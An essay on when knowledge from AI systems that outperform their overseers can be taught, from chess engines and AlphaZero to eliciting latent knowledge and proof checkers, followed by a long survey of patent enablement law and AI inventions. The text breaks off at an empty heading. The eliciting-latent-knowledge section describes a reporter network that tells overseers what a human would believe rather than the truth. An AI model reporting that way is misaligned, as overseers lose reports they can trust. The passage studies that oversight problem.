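# Extracting teachable knowledge from AI systems that outperform their overseers

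## What it means to learn from a system that outperforms its overseers

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do particular jobs better than their overseers, the people who judge and direct their work. Chess programs passed the best human players in the late 1990s, and later systems have done the same in Go, predicting the shapes of proteins and parts of mathematics. Such a system may have learned something useful that people do not yet know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, call this machine-unique knowledge. The practical question is when people can turn such knowledge into an explanation they can check, learn and use on new problems.

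A player can memorise a winning chess move and learn nothing that helps in other positions. During the 2010 world championship match between Viswanathan Anand and Veselin Topalov, the ninth game came close to an ending in which White has two rooks and a pawn against Black's queen. The computer scientist and chess master Ken Regan looked up one such position in an endgame database, which lists the result of best play for every arrangement of a few pieces. *Can We Solve Chess One Day?* (Regan, 2010) reports that White can force checkmate in 99 moves, and that the only winning first move is to move the king from f2 to g2. The move gives no check and does nothing to advance the pawn that White needs to promote. Regan called it "a move neither of us understands", though anyone can confirm from the table that it wins.

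The other move came from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero often advanced its h-pawn, at the edge of the board, up to the opponent's castled king. Nielsen (2019), who headed world champion Magnus Carlsen's analytical team, explains why in *When Magnus met AlphaZero*. A white pawn on h6 restricts the black king and can trap its defending bishop in the corner. If Black tries to break out by advancing the f-pawn, this opens a diagonal along which White often has a decisive check. White can therefore take time over the attack, even when a pawn down. Carlsen used the plan against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov in Stavanger in June 2019, and Nielsen judged Black strategically lost, although Mamedyarov escaped with a draw. According to Nielsen's analysis, Mamedyarov, again playing Black, could have used a similar h-pawn advance against Carlsen two months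 earlier. He did not, and nobody mentioned it in the live commentary or at the press conference. This is a colleague's account of one drawn game, so it cannot show that the idea won Carlsen any points, but it gives a reason for the move that players can apply with either colour and from different openings.

### Four achievements

People who speak of understanding a machine's discovery may mean any of four achievements, and each can occur without some of the others.

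A certificate is anything that lets someone check that a result is right without understanding it. An endgame database serves as one, although a programming error can make it wrong. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, knew of only one way to validate such a database, which was to build another from scratch and compare the two.

An explanation gives the reason a result holds. In the h-pawn example, people supplied that reason. DeepMind published AlphaZero's games with little commentary. The chess writers Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, who had access to the developers and to many unpublished games, formed hypotheses about its play and asked for experiments to test them. Their account may be true of chess without being a faithful explanation, which would describe what produced the program's output. Establishing that an explanation is faithful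 requires looking inside the program.

Teaching changes what a learner can do. Teachability measures this change as the learner's improvement on new examples of a concept after instruction. A reader may find an explanation perfectly clear without improving on new examples. Building on a discovery goes further than teaching, because people use the discovery to reach something the machine did not supply, such as a new opening plan or another theorem.

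In the 1980s, Donald Michie, a founder of British AI research, and the cognitive psychologist Jean Hayes-Michie explored how someone can have one of these achievements without another, again using chess endings. Their collaborator John Roycroft, an endgame scholar, studied the ending of two bishops against a knight, which can take 66 moves to win even with perfect play. He worked from about a dozen sample solutions for about three months, without access to the database, and then played ten test positions against it. He won eight and gave up the other two after about 70 moves each. His wins were slow, and over all ten positions the shortest possible solutions added up to only 38% of the moves he took. Michie and Hayes-Michie called this partial mastery.

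A harder ending, queen against two bishops, yielded less. They sent a 71-move winning line to 13 chess masters and analysts and asked them to describe its main features. Three replied, all asking for anonymity. One likened the winning king and queen to a shepherd and dog. The longest reply identified many familiar manoeuvres but no pattern in their order, and its author suspected that none existed. "To teach, we shall devise patterns, real or imaginary," this master wrote. But the same master thought players had learned something valuable from the computer, which was that the ending is a win except against one known defensive formation. A player who would once have conceded a draw will now try to win. Players can thus build on a checked result without having an explanation for it. Three replies are weak evidence about whether the ending has a pattern, and Michie and Hayes-Michie report no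 test of whether the descriptions helped anyone play it.

### Michie's criteria

Michie made teaching part of a definition of machine learning in 1988. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, restate the definition as three criteria:

- A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data.
- It meets the strong criterion if it also provides its hypotheses in symbolic form, for example as logical rules.
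- It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches the hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than a person who has studied the training data alone.

A student who improves after reading the machine's rules might have improved as much from the examples alone, so a fair test needs a comparison group that studies the examples without the machine's help. Muggleton and colleagues place most of modern machine learning at the weak level and knew of no earlier attempt to demonstrate the ultra-strong criterion. Asking people whether an explanation looks good doesn't test whether they learned from it. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports a systematic gap between quality scores for explanations written by language models and what people learned from them.

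The requirement of symbolic form is more debatable. A system that taught through well-chosen examples, without stating a rule, would fail the strong criterion no matter how much its students improved. Schut and colleagues taught AlphaZero's concepts to chess grandmasters this way.

### What humans know and what machines know

Schut and colleagues describe the problem with two overlapping sets. H is the concepts and knowledge that humans have, together with the abilities these make possible, and M is the machine's equivalent. The overlap, M ∩ H, is what both know, H − M is what only humans know, and M − H is machine-unique knowledge. Their best-known example of this is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, a strong and novel move that surprised both the commentators and Lee.

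H depends on which people are counted. A champion's H contains much that a club player's does not, and some of M − H may be too hard for either to learn. Schut and colleagues use the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a range of things that a learner can do with help but not alone. They chose elite grandmasters because AlphaZero's concepts were most likely to fall within that range for them.

They also list three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. Their study leaves computing power aside, and older chess engines show why. Programmers wrote human masters' knowledge into those engines and then added speed. According to *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025), a grandmaster examines about 100 positions per turn and a machine more than ten million. A player who learns that the engine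 won by examining ten million positions has learned nothing usable. Regan makes a related point about endgame tables. The rules of chess fit on half a page and determine every entry, but there may be no way to work out the entries for one position much faster than by building the whole table, in which case a teacher has no shortcut to pass on.

The boundary is not sharp. Computing power alone produced the table for two bishops against a knight, yet Roycroft still found patterns in its play. AlphaZero also searches ahead. But Anicker notes that Leela Chess Zero, an engine based on AlphaZero, overtook the best conventional engine in 2019 while calculating about a thousandth as many moves. More of its strength must therefore come from learned judgement.

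A real pattern can still be too complex for a person to learn. Michie discussed how the effort of writing a program down and of carrying it out affects people's understanding of it. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) builds on this and conjectures that a machine's theory does harm when learning it requires searching through more possibilities than working memory can manage. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Lun Ai and colleagues, 2020) had already found that people given theories outside this "cognitive window" did worse than people who learned unaided.

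### Why overseers care

An overseer who is weaker than the system cannot judge its output by skill alone. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the champion chess program Belle, met this problem early. In his introduction to Regan's article, Richard Lipton recalls Thompson explaining why chess programs were so hard to get right. The program searched a huge set of positions and produced one move. As long as that move was legal, the programmer had no sign of an error until the program unexpectedly lost.

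Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted machine knowledge in a form that both computers and people could interpret, and they considered it dangerous to automate air-traffic control or nuclear accident warnings without such a form. The concern now extends to research. In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the human scientist's role can shrink to defining the objective, prompting the AI system and supervising it. Supervisors need to tell good results from bad ones, and scientists who no longer supply the main ideas have less basis for doing so. For a single result, a sound certificate may be enough. Overseers need explanations more when no certificate exists, as with most medical predictions, or when they must decide whether a finding will hold under conditions nobody has checked.

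### Reading a network, and microscope AI

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, and the numbers it computes along the way are its activations. For one input, a layer's activations form a list of *d* numbers, which researchers treat as a point *z* in a *d*-dimensional space. Many assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, called a concept vector.

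A linear probe tests for such a direction. The researcher collects inputs with and without the concept, records *z* for each, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·z + b* is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent. The probe's accuracy on new inputs measures how well the direction *w* picks out the concept. Schut and colleagues call linearity a strong assumption with a surprising amount of evidence behind it, and they accept that it may miss some concepts. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain information about the concept, which the network may or may not use. Because somebody has to label the inputs, an ordinary probe finds only concepts that people already have, those in M ∩ H. Finding concepts in M − H requires a method that works without such labels.

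Microscope AI is a proposal to make this kind of reading the whole purpose of building a model. The idea comes from Chris Olah, a pioneer of research into how neural networks work. Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) and *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers train a model to predict some body of data and inspect it to make sure it is not searching for ways to reach a goal. They then study what it has learned about the data, and people use that knowledge to make their own decisions. Nobody deploys the model to act, which removes many of the ways it could do damage.

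The main objection, which Hubinger also considers, is that the approach may not be competitive. Better-informed people may be enough for a few important decisions, but they cannot replace a system that makes thousands of small ones quickly, and a rival who deploys a similar model directly may gain far more from it. The proposal also depends on tools that can find unfamiliar concepts. According to Schut and colleagues, most research of this kind has stayed within M ∩ H, and a microscope with that limit would show people only what they already know.

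### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021) explain why simply asking a model what it knows might not produce a trustworthy answer. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's cameras will show after any sequence of actions. Suppose a thief will take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The forecast video will look fine to a person, but the predictor's activations may still contain the information that the diamond is gone, since the forecast depends on the tampering. The task is to train another network, the reporter, to read those activations and answer truthfully whether the diamond is still there.

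The difficulty is that people can supply correct training answers only for cases they can judge. A reporter that honestly translates the predictor's information will match all of those answers, but so will one that works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. The two differ only when the cameras mislead, which is when the overseer most needs the truth. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described how each of a series of training methods could still produce the reporter that imitates human belief.

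One objection is that the predictor may not represent the world in terms of diamonds at all. If its categories differ enough from human ones, there may be no clear fact about what it "knows" of the diamond. The three authors discuss this mismatch and ask for correct answers only in unambiguous cases. This keeps the problem well defined but limits what a solution would teach. A perfect reporter would give true answers to questions that people already know how to ask. Overseers could check much more with its help, but a concept in M − H would stay there until someone found a way to ask about it.

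### Proof checkers

In mathematics, an overseer can often verify a model's proof with a proof checker, a program that checks each step, instead of relying on the model's claim that the proof is correct. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, the author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results, whether a person or a machine wrote it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) counts formally verified deduction among the parts of science in which AI systems already have superhuman powers once connected to a proof system.

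The overseer still has to read the formal statement of the theorem and the definitions behind it, because Lean will also accept a valid proof of a slightly different claim. Once the overseer has confirmed the statement, a proof that passes is unusually strong evidence that the theorem is true. But the proof may be so long that nobody will ever read it, and Lean's kernel checks it by the same rules as a short proof whose central idea a student could use on the next problem.

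## What a patent must teach: the enablement test

Patent law has long had to settle when a written account of a discovery is good enough for other people to use, which is close to the overseer's question. A patent lets the inventor stop others from making, using or selling the invention for a limited time, usually ending 20 years after the application. In exchange, the inventor must tell the public how to make and use it. Lawyers call this duty enablement.

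A US patent has a specification, which describes the invention and usually gives examples, and claims, which define what others may not do without permission. Under section 112(a) of title 35 of the United States Code, the specification must describe the invention, and how to make and use it, in "full, clear, concise, and exact terms" that enable "any person skilled in the art" to make and use it. This person is a hypothetical ordinary practitioner who knows the field's literature and routine methods, and can fill some gaps and run some tests. A claim is invalid if, even with the specification, this person would need too much trial and error to make and use the invention. Courts call this "undue experimentation", a phrase that does not appear in the statute.

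Courts find two separate requirements in this sentence, which *Teva Pharmaceuticals International GmbH v. Eli Lilly and Company* (2026) sets out. It is a decision of the Federal Circuit, the court that hears US patent appeals. The written description requirement is that the specification must show the inventors had actually invented what they claim by the date they filed. Enablement concerns what a reader can do with the specification. An application by the biotechnology company Seagen illustrates a failure of written description. Part of its invention was a chain of four amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and the application listed 83 possibilities for each place, which gives 83⁴, or more than 47 million, chains. Seagen later claimed only chains made from two of the 83, and a Texas jury awarded it more than $41 million from Daiichi Sankyo. IP Update's *From genus to subgenus*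 (2025) reports that the Federal Circuit threw out the verdict because the application had not described that small group. A chemist might have been able to make such a chain from the list, but this would not show that Seagen had thought of the group. A companion Federal Circuit opinion, *Seagen Inc. v. Daiichi Sankyo, Inc* (2025), records that the claims also failed the enablement requirement, and claims often, but not always, meet or fail both requirements together.

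### Amgen v. Sanofi

The leading modern case on enablement is *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023. LDL cholesterol contributes to heart disease, and receptors on the surface of cells remove it from the blood. An enzyme called PCSK9 binds to those receptors and causes the body to destroy them. Antibodies are proteins that attach to specific targets, and some can attach to PCSK9 and block it from binding to the receptors, which then keep removing cholesterol. Amgen sells one such antibody as Repatha, and Sanofi and Regeneron sell a competitor, Praluent.

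Amgen's two patents gave the amino acid sequences of 26 antibodies and the three-dimensional structures of two of them. But the claims covered every antibody that binds to one or more of 15 listed amino acids on PCSK9 (at least two, in some claims) and blocks PCSK9 from binding to the receptor. Both conditions concern what an antibody does rather than its sequence, and potentially millions of antibodies that Amgen had never described met them.

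Amgen sued in 2014. Sanofi conceded that Praluent fell within selected claims but argued that those claims were invalid. Two juries sided with Amgen. After the second verdict, the trial judge upheld the jury on written description but overruled it on enablement, and Amgen appealed.

The Federal Circuit's *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2021) opinion explains why the judges agreed with him. Amgen's claims extended to antibodies that bind to all of the listed amino acids, but none of its examples bound to more than nine, and three of the amino acids had no example that bound to them. One of Amgen's experts admitted that scientists could not yet translate an antibody's sequence into a known three-dimensional structure. Another conceded that changing an amino acid can change what an antibody does, so each change would need to be tested. Amgen answered that Sanofi had not identified a single antibody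 that a skilled person could not make by following the patents.

The specification offered two ways of finding more antibodies, and Chief Judge Moore later set out the Supreme Court's reasoning about both in *Baxalta Incorporated v. Genentech, Inc.* (2023). Amgen called one of them a roadmap. It had four steps:

1. Generate a range of antibodies in the laboratory.
2. Test which of them bind to PCSK9.
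3. Test which of those bind at the claimed spot.
4. Test which of those block PCSK9 from the receptor.

In the other method, conservative substitution, the scientist starts with an antibody that works, swaps some of its amino acids for others with similar properties, and tests whether the new antibody works too.

The Court, in a unanimous opinion by Justice Neil Gorsuch, called these two methods "little more than two research assignments". The roadmap repeated the trial and error by which Amgen had found its own examples. Given the state of the science, the result of a substitution was uncertain until someone tested it. The Court borrowed a comparison from one of the briefs, in which a lock has 100 tumblers with 20 positions each, allowing 20¹⁰⁰ settings, and an inventor finds 26 that open it. The inventor then claims every setting that opens the lock and tells readers to try settings at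 random and write down the ones that work. They may well find some, but they are no better at it than the inventor was.

Amgen had told the Court that a skilled person who follows the roadmap gets new claimed antibodies every time, and that nobody disputed this. This argument failed because Amgen had claimed the whole class, so the specification had to enable all of it. "The more one claims, the more one must enable," the Court wrote. One or a few examples can be enough if the inventor also discloses a quality that runs through the class and makes its members suitable for the purpose. Amgen had not disclosed such a quality, which would have let a reader tell in advance which antibodies would work.

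### The older cases

The Court presented this as old law, and Goodwin's *Supreme Court Affirms Amgen Patents’ Invalidity in Closely Watched Enablement Case* (2023) likewise found no major change to the doctrine, although Amgen and several of its supporters had asked for one.

Samuel Morse's patent described a working telegraph and also claimed the use of electric current, "however developed", to print characters at a distance. In *O'Reilly v. Morse* (1854), the Supreme Court rejected that claim because it would have covered every future way of getting the result, including ways Morse knew nothing about and could not have taught. The case established that a person who has found one way to get a result cannot patent the result itself.

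*The Incandescent Lamp Patent* (1895) extended this from results to materials. William Sawyer and Albon Man had made a lamp with a conductor of carbonised paper, and they claimed conductors made from any carbonised fibrous or textile material. Thomas Edison, whose lamps were the real target of the suit, had tried thousands of plant materials and found most of them useless before he chose a particular bamboo. The phrase "general quality" comes from this case. Sawyer and Man might have kept the broad claim if they had found a quality common to fibrous and textile materials that made them suitable, but they had only found that carbonised paper worked and guessed that similar materials would too.

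*Holland Furniture v. Perkins Glue* (1928) is the closest of the three to *Amgen*, because the patent claim defined the glue by how well it performed. Perkins had made a starch glue good enough to replace animal glue in wood veneering, and it claimed all starch glues that were as good. A manufacturer who wanted to use a different starch would have had to experiment to find out whether that starch could be made to work.

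Two further decisions show how much testing an inventor may leave to the reader. The patent in *Wood v. Underhill* (1846) was for mixing coal dust into clay before firing bricks. It gave a general rule for the proportions and warned that some clays need more dust and some less. The patent in *Minerals Separation v. Hyde* (1916) was for separating metal from crushed ore with air and a very small amount of oil. Because ores differ, each needed preliminary tests to find the right treatment. The Court accepted both. The brick patent gave brickmakers a working process and a direction in which to adjust it, which was more than Sawyer and Man gave a lampmaker choosing a plant. The Court said in *Minerals Separation* and again in *Amgen* that how much testing is reasonable depends on the invention and its field.

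### The Wands factors

Reasonableness needs some content if judges are to apply it consistently. Most of that content comes from *In re Wands*, an earlier antibody case in which the Federal Circuit (1988) adopted eight factors from a patent office decision:

- how much experimentation the reader would need to do;
- how much guidance the specification gives;
- whether it includes working examples;
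- what kind of invention it is;
- what the field already knew;
- how skilled its practitioners are;
- how predictable results in the field are;
- how broad the claims are.

No factor decides the matter alone, and the court gave no formula for combining them.

Jack Wands and his co-inventors had developed a test for hepatitis B that used IgM antibodies, whereas most such tests used another type, IgG. The antibodies had to bind very tightly to a protein on the surface of the virus. To get them, the inventors immunised mice, took antibody-producing cells from the spleen and fused them with cancer cells. Each resulting hybrid cell line, or hybridoma, makes a single kind of antibody and can divide indefinitely.

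The first four fusion experiments produced nothing. The next six produced 143 hybridomas whose antibodies bound well to the viral protein. The inventors picked nine for full analysis and froze the rest. Four of the nine fell within the claims. Of the other five, three were IgG and two were IgM whose binding strength nobody measured precisely.

The patent office divided 4 by 143, got 2.8%, and concluded that the method was unreliable. Wands divided 4 by 9 and got 44%. The court preferred Wands's figure because it thought it harsh to count 134 untested cell lines as failures when all of them made antibodies that bound well. But 44% is not an especially good estimate for the untested lines either, since nothing in the opinion indicates that the inventors chose the nine at random. The court did not need a precise rate, because it said that people in the field understood an "experiment" to be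 the whole attempt, from immunising the mice to screening the antibodies. Wands had completed that procedure three times, counting one run after the application, and had obtained a suitable antibody each time.

Most of the factors favored the inventors. They had described the procedure in detail and had working examples, the methods were well known, and practitioners were highly skilled and expected to screen many hybridomas to find a good one. The amount of experimentation was therefore ordinary for the field. Neither side gave the court evidence of how much screening practitioners would consider excessive. The court did not separately weigh the breadth of the claims.

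Amgen lost because its claims were too broad. The *Wands* patent mainly claimed a hepatitis test that used a suitable antibody, and a reader needed only one such antibody to run it. Amgen claimed the antibodies themselves, for any use, and trial evidence indicated that its examples came from a small part of the claimed range and that results elsewhere were hard to predict. The Federal Circuit also stressed that it had not held in *Wands* that all broad antibody claims are valid, and that each case depends on its facts.

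This explanation is incomplete, because Wands's claims also extended to antibodies that nobody had yet made, which a reader could find only by screening. Nobody in 1988 asked whether a reader could find them all. The problem was clearer in *Baxalta*, where the claims covered every antibody that binds to a certain blood-clotting factor and increases its activity. The inventors had used the same hybridoma technique as Wands, screened thousands of antibodies, found that 1.6% did what they wanted, and disclosed eleven. Baxalta argued that the procedure yields at least one claimed antibody every time. The court assumed this was true and still ruled against Baxalta, because a reader could identify the other claimed antibodies only by making and testing them. *Enabling biotech genus claims defined only by function*, by the law firm Kilpatrick, objects that the court ignored how similar the technology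 was to that in *Wands*. The court said that *Wands* remained good law and that it saw no meaningful difference between "undue" and "unreasonable" experimentation.

### Rulings from 2023 to 2026

The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Guidelines for Assessing Enablement in Utility Applications and Patents* (2024) tell examiners to keep using the *Wands* factors in every field of technology, and to give reasons and evidence based on those factors when they reject a claim. The guidelines, which do not have the force of law, apply *Amgen* to all inventions because the Supreme Court relied in it on earlier cases about telegraphs, lamps and glue.

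Two 2023 rulings show that the enablement rule extends beyond antibodies. In *Medytox v. Galderma*, the claim covered a botulinum toxin treatment to which at least 50% of patients respond. The Federal Circuit read that range as running up to 100%, but a skilled reader could not have got above 62% without undue experimentation. In *In re Starrett*, the applicant sought a patent on software for "augmented telepathic data". The claim contained 47 clauses joined by "or", and the patent office counted more than 140 trillion possible combinations, which equals 2⁴⁷ if each clause offers two options. Knobbe Martens' *Well-Known Genus, Novel Method* reports that courts in later cases have tended to strike down broad claims to things defined by their function and to treat new uses of known things more leniently.

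*Teva v. Eli Lilly*, from April 2026, is the main example of the lenient side. Teva claimed the treatment of headache with humanised antibodies that block CGRP, a protein that widens blood vessels and has a role in headaches. Humanised antibodies are altered so that a person's immune system will accept them. The specification disclosed only one. A jury found for Teva, the trial judge overruled it, and the Federal Circuit reinstated the finding that the claims were valid. Mouse antibodies against CGRP were already well known and humanising them was routine, as Lilly itself had said when attacking other Teva patents as obvious. The open question had been which of the humanised antibodies treat headache, and a skilled reader would have understood from the specification that all of them do. The Federal Circuit wrote that tracking down every one would be "extra credit", because Teva had not claimed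 the antibodies themselves.

A method claim can also fail the enablement test. The Federal Circuit's *Wyeth LLC v. AstraZeneca Pharmaceuticals LP* (July 2026) cost Wyeth a $107.5 million verdict. Wyeth claimed a treatment for lung cancers that resist two older drugs, in which the patient takes a daily "unit dosage" of a compound that binds permanently to a certain receptor. The specification named three compounds and reported that they killed cancer cells in the laboratory. It gave no example of a patient dose, only projected ranges such as 1 to 1,000 mg a day, with the remark that a skilled person would know the effective dose. One of the inventors agreed at trial that the laboratory concentrations were five times what a patient could take. The court held that a skilled person's general knowledge may supplement a disclosure but cannot replace its most important part. Here that part was the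 dose, which a doctor would need from the patent.

### The dispute over full scope

Eight law professors, including Mark Lemley of Stanford, had opposed this line of decisions before *Amgen* reached the Supreme Court. They argued that the Federal Circuit had stopped asking whether a reader's experimentation is undue and now asked how long it would take to make and screen every member of a class, which nobody ever wants to do. A doctor or drug company needs an antibody that works, and Amgen's patents let a competent laboratory produce more of them. Under a full-scope rule, a claim to almost any large class will fail if its members need testing. The inventor is then left with narrow claims, and a competitor can learn from the patent and avoid them by changing a few amino acids. The court in *In re Fuetterer* (1963), which *Teva* quotes at length, took this worry seriously. The inventor had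 claimed a rubber mixture for tyre treads that could contain any inorganic salt with a certain property, but the specification named only four. The leading opinion allowed the claim, partly because a rival could otherwise have avoided it by using a fifth.

When Amgen asked for a rehearing, Judge Alan Lourie, who had written the Federal Circuit's decision against the company, replied in a second *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2021) opinion. He denied that the court had counted antibodies or required anyone to make them all. Amgen's guidance covered a small area, he explained, but its claims extended to distant parts of the class that might be very hard to reach. Broad claims with proper support remained "alive and well". Amgen also held a separate patent on the antibody it had developed, and the doctrine of equivalents can protect an inventor against copies that differ only trivially. Someone who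 finds a substantially different antibody has made a contribution too, and a claim over the whole class would discourage that person from looking. Lourie added that a claim defined by function is circular, since often nobody can tell whether an antibody falls within it until someone has made and tested it.

This reply is persuasive on the facts of *Amgen*, because Amgen had no examples from parts of the claimed range. It is less persuasive for *Baxalta*, where the court relied on the need for trial and error and did not identify any distant part of the class that the procedure would miss. A weaker version of the professors' point also holds. If the only way to find new members is to test them, the claim will fail even if a reader could get as many as anyone could use. *Fuetterer* does not support such claims, because its inventor was not claiming the salts. The full-scope rule protects the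 freedom of other researchers to find and own the members that the first inventor did not reach.

### Knowing how without knowing why

None of these rulings requires an inventor to explain why the invention works. In *Diamond Rubber Co. v. Consolidated Rubber Tire Co.* (1911), a case about rubber tyres for carriages, the Supreme Court said that a patentee may be "baldly empirical" and need not understand or be able to state the scientific principles behind the invention. The Federal Circuit repeated this in *Newman v. Quigg* (1989), but added that an inventor whose theory is wrong or missing must still teach others how to achieve the claimed result. Joseph Newman had applied for a patent on a machine that supposedly gave out more energy than it took in. He lost because government tests found that it did not.

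People used many medical inventions long before anyone could explain them. Bayer obtained a US patent on aspirin in 1900. A chemist could make the compound from the specification and a doctor could prescribe it, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not work out how it relieves pain and inflammation until 1971. Some inventions do not even need a recipe. As the court noted in *Wands*, words alone may not enable anyone to obtain a particular microorganism or cell line. The inventor can instead deposit a sample with a recognised collection, which supplies it to the public once the patent issues. A laboratory can then order the sample, grow it and use what it produces, even if no one has described how the cells produce it.

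Understanding why an invention works can still support a broader claim. Chief Judge Moore observed in *Baxalta* that the patent did not describe why the eleven antibodies worked or why the others had failed. She was not adding a duty to give reasons. Had the inventors known the reason, they might have been able to tell readers which untested antibodies would work, and might then have been able to claim the whole class. The law requires the ability to predict, though, and a dependable generalisation can provide that without a theory. In *Teva*, it was enough that a skilled reader would expect every humanised antibody that blocks CGRP to treat headache.

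## Applying the enablement test to AI inventions and AI explanations

Some patents cover a device or method that includes a trained model, and their readers must be able to produce a working model. Others cover something people found with a model's help, such as a drug. Both kinds must meet the enablement test, but their readers need different information.

### Inventions that contain a model

The European Patent Office (EPO) calls its version of enablement "sufficiency of disclosure". An application must describe the invention clearly and completely enough for a skilled person to carry it out. The office's appeal boards also require that this person be able to carry out everything the claim covers without "undue burden", a limit similar to the American one on undue experimentation.

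Training makes a model hard to disclose. Aboy, Lath and colleagues (2024) explain in *The sufficiency of disclosure of AI inventions* that an AI system can count as a generic model before training, and that the training data turn it into a system for a particular problem. A reader who has the network's design but no suitable data therefore lacks much of the invention.

The EPO Boards of Appeal first dealt with this in *T 0161/18 (Äquivalenter Aortendruck/ARC SEIBERSDORF)* (2020). The applicant wanted to calculate cardiac output, the amount of blood the heart pumps in a given time, from blood pressure measured away from the heart. A neural network would convert that pressure curve into the equivalent pressure in the aorta, the large artery that leaves the heart. The application's only guidance on training was that the data should come from patients of varied age, sex, build and health, so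 that the network would not become too specialised. The Boards held that a skilled person could not repeat the training from this, because the application did not identify which input data were suitable or supply even one suitable data set.

The same gap counted against the applicant on inventiveness. The applicant argued that the network accounted for resonance in the arteries between the aorta and the point of measurement. The board was not convinced, because the claim specified only that learning would set the network's numerical weights, as it does in any neural network. A 2001 conference paper had also described a network for estimating aortic pressure from the pulse at the radial artery, in the forearm.

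The decision is a weak guide to other cases. The board raised the disclosure objection itself, the applicant never answered it, and the board did not discuss whether a reader could have learned from the 2001 paper how to train the network. In *T 0048/24* (2025), the EPO Boards of Appeal said that the earlier decision did not explain in detail what information was missing, and declined to draw general criteria from it. They saw no reason to treat machine learning differently from other fields.

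This later case was argued more fully on both sides. Ebara Environmental Plant owned a patent on a device that learns to estimate the composition of waste from images of the pit where it is stored, and Hitachi Zosen Inova opposed it. The claim covered any "data of" an image, from the raw picture to an average colour, and any "value representing composition", such as water content or calorific value (the heat released by burning). The patent left the type of model open and contained no worked example. Ebara later filed details of a system that sorted waste into three grades of calorific value, as plant operators do by eye. The board accepted that this showed one way to make the invention work, but the details were not in the patent, and the claim was much broader. For example, it also covered a flammability index in steps of 1%, and the board could not see how someone would produce that from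 three coarse grades.

The board revoked the patent because readers had no criteria for telling which combinations of data, model and output were likely to work, so they would have had to try them one by one. Readers of Amgen's patents had been in the same position with untested antibodies. The board stressed that neither the breadth of the claim nor the effort of training and testing any single model was the whole problem.

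In T 1669/21, another patent owner had argued that machine learning makes such criteria unnecessary. The patent concerned the wear of the heat-resistant lining in vessels for molten metal. According to the EPO's digest of its case law, the owner said that a model learns to predict the wear without anyone knowing its causes, and filters out irrelevant inputs during training. The board rejected this argument because readers would still have had to choose a model and its inputs without guidance, and the owner could not plausibly show that training would succeed on the small data set it had used. In T 1191/19, which concerned predicting the right treatment for individual patients, the application did not even state the minimum number of patients whose data the model needed. That board compared the disclosure to "an invitation to a research programme", much as the US Supreme Court spoke of research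 assignments in *Amgen*.

The EPO's *3.3 Mathematical methods*, a section of its guidelines for examiners, requires applicants to disclose the characteristics of the training data on which the result depends, unless a skilled person could work them out without undue burden. Applicants do not generally have to provide the data itself. They can show that the result is real through explanations, mathematical proof or experimental data, but not by mere assertion. Test results can therefore take the place of an explanation. According to the law firm Marks & Clerk, the 2026 revision of the guidelines adds an example in which the application must make it "credible" that the claimed effect can be achieved.

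### Claims to what a program achieves

US patent claims often describe software by its results. Under the USPTO's *Examining Computer-Implemented Functional Claim Limitations for Compliance With 35 U.S.C. 112* (2019), examiners of such claims should look for an algorithm, a finite sequence of steps that the applicant can give as a formula, in prose or as a flow chart. To meet the written description requirement, the specification itself must explain how the program achieves the result, even if a skilled programmer could write a program to do the job.

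Enablement is more lenient, since programming is fairly predictable and applicants may leave out what programmers already know, though they must still explain whatever is new. In *Sitrick v. Dreamworks* (2008), the claims covered putting a user's voice or image into video games and films, but the specification taught the method only for games. The claims failed because a skilled person could not have adapted the method to films without undue experimentation.

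A duty to explain how a program works may not require an account of what a trained network has learned. The 2019 guidance does not discuss neural networks, and its definition of an algorithm is arguably broad enough to include multiplying inputs by a long list of weights. That list would specify the computation exactly but give a reader almost no idea why it works.

### Inventions found with AI

Only a human can be an inventor under US law. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases. A person must have conceived the invention, meaning they had a "definite and permanent idea" of it, clear enough that making it would take only ordinary skill. They must also be able to describe it in particular terms. Someone who patents a molecule that a model suggested must therefore know what the molecule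 is, but need not know how the model arrived at it. The guidance does not settle whether a person who simply recognises a good suggestion has conceived it.

European law has reached a similar result through different reasoning. Just Patent Law (2026) quotes appeal decision T 0528/25, in which the board reasoned that developing an invention with an AI machine also takes some human input. Applicants can therefore, in principle, name a person who made a causal contribution as the inventor.

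The US guidance creates no duty to disclose the AI's role, and the patent office generally presumes that the named inventors are the true ones. Applicants still have a general duty to disclose anything they know to be material to patentability, which would include the fact that no human conceived the invention. The enablement requirement adds little to this duty, because a reader who wants to make and use a drug needs the recipe and the dose, but usually not the history of its discovery.

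The model matters more if the inventor claims a whole class. Suppose a company uses a model to predict which of a million antibodies will work, confirms 20 of them in tests and claims every one that works. Readers without the model would have to test the rest themselves, as with Amgen's patent. To support the claim, the company would probably have to disclose the model or another reliable way of making the same predictions.

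### A skilled person with AI tools

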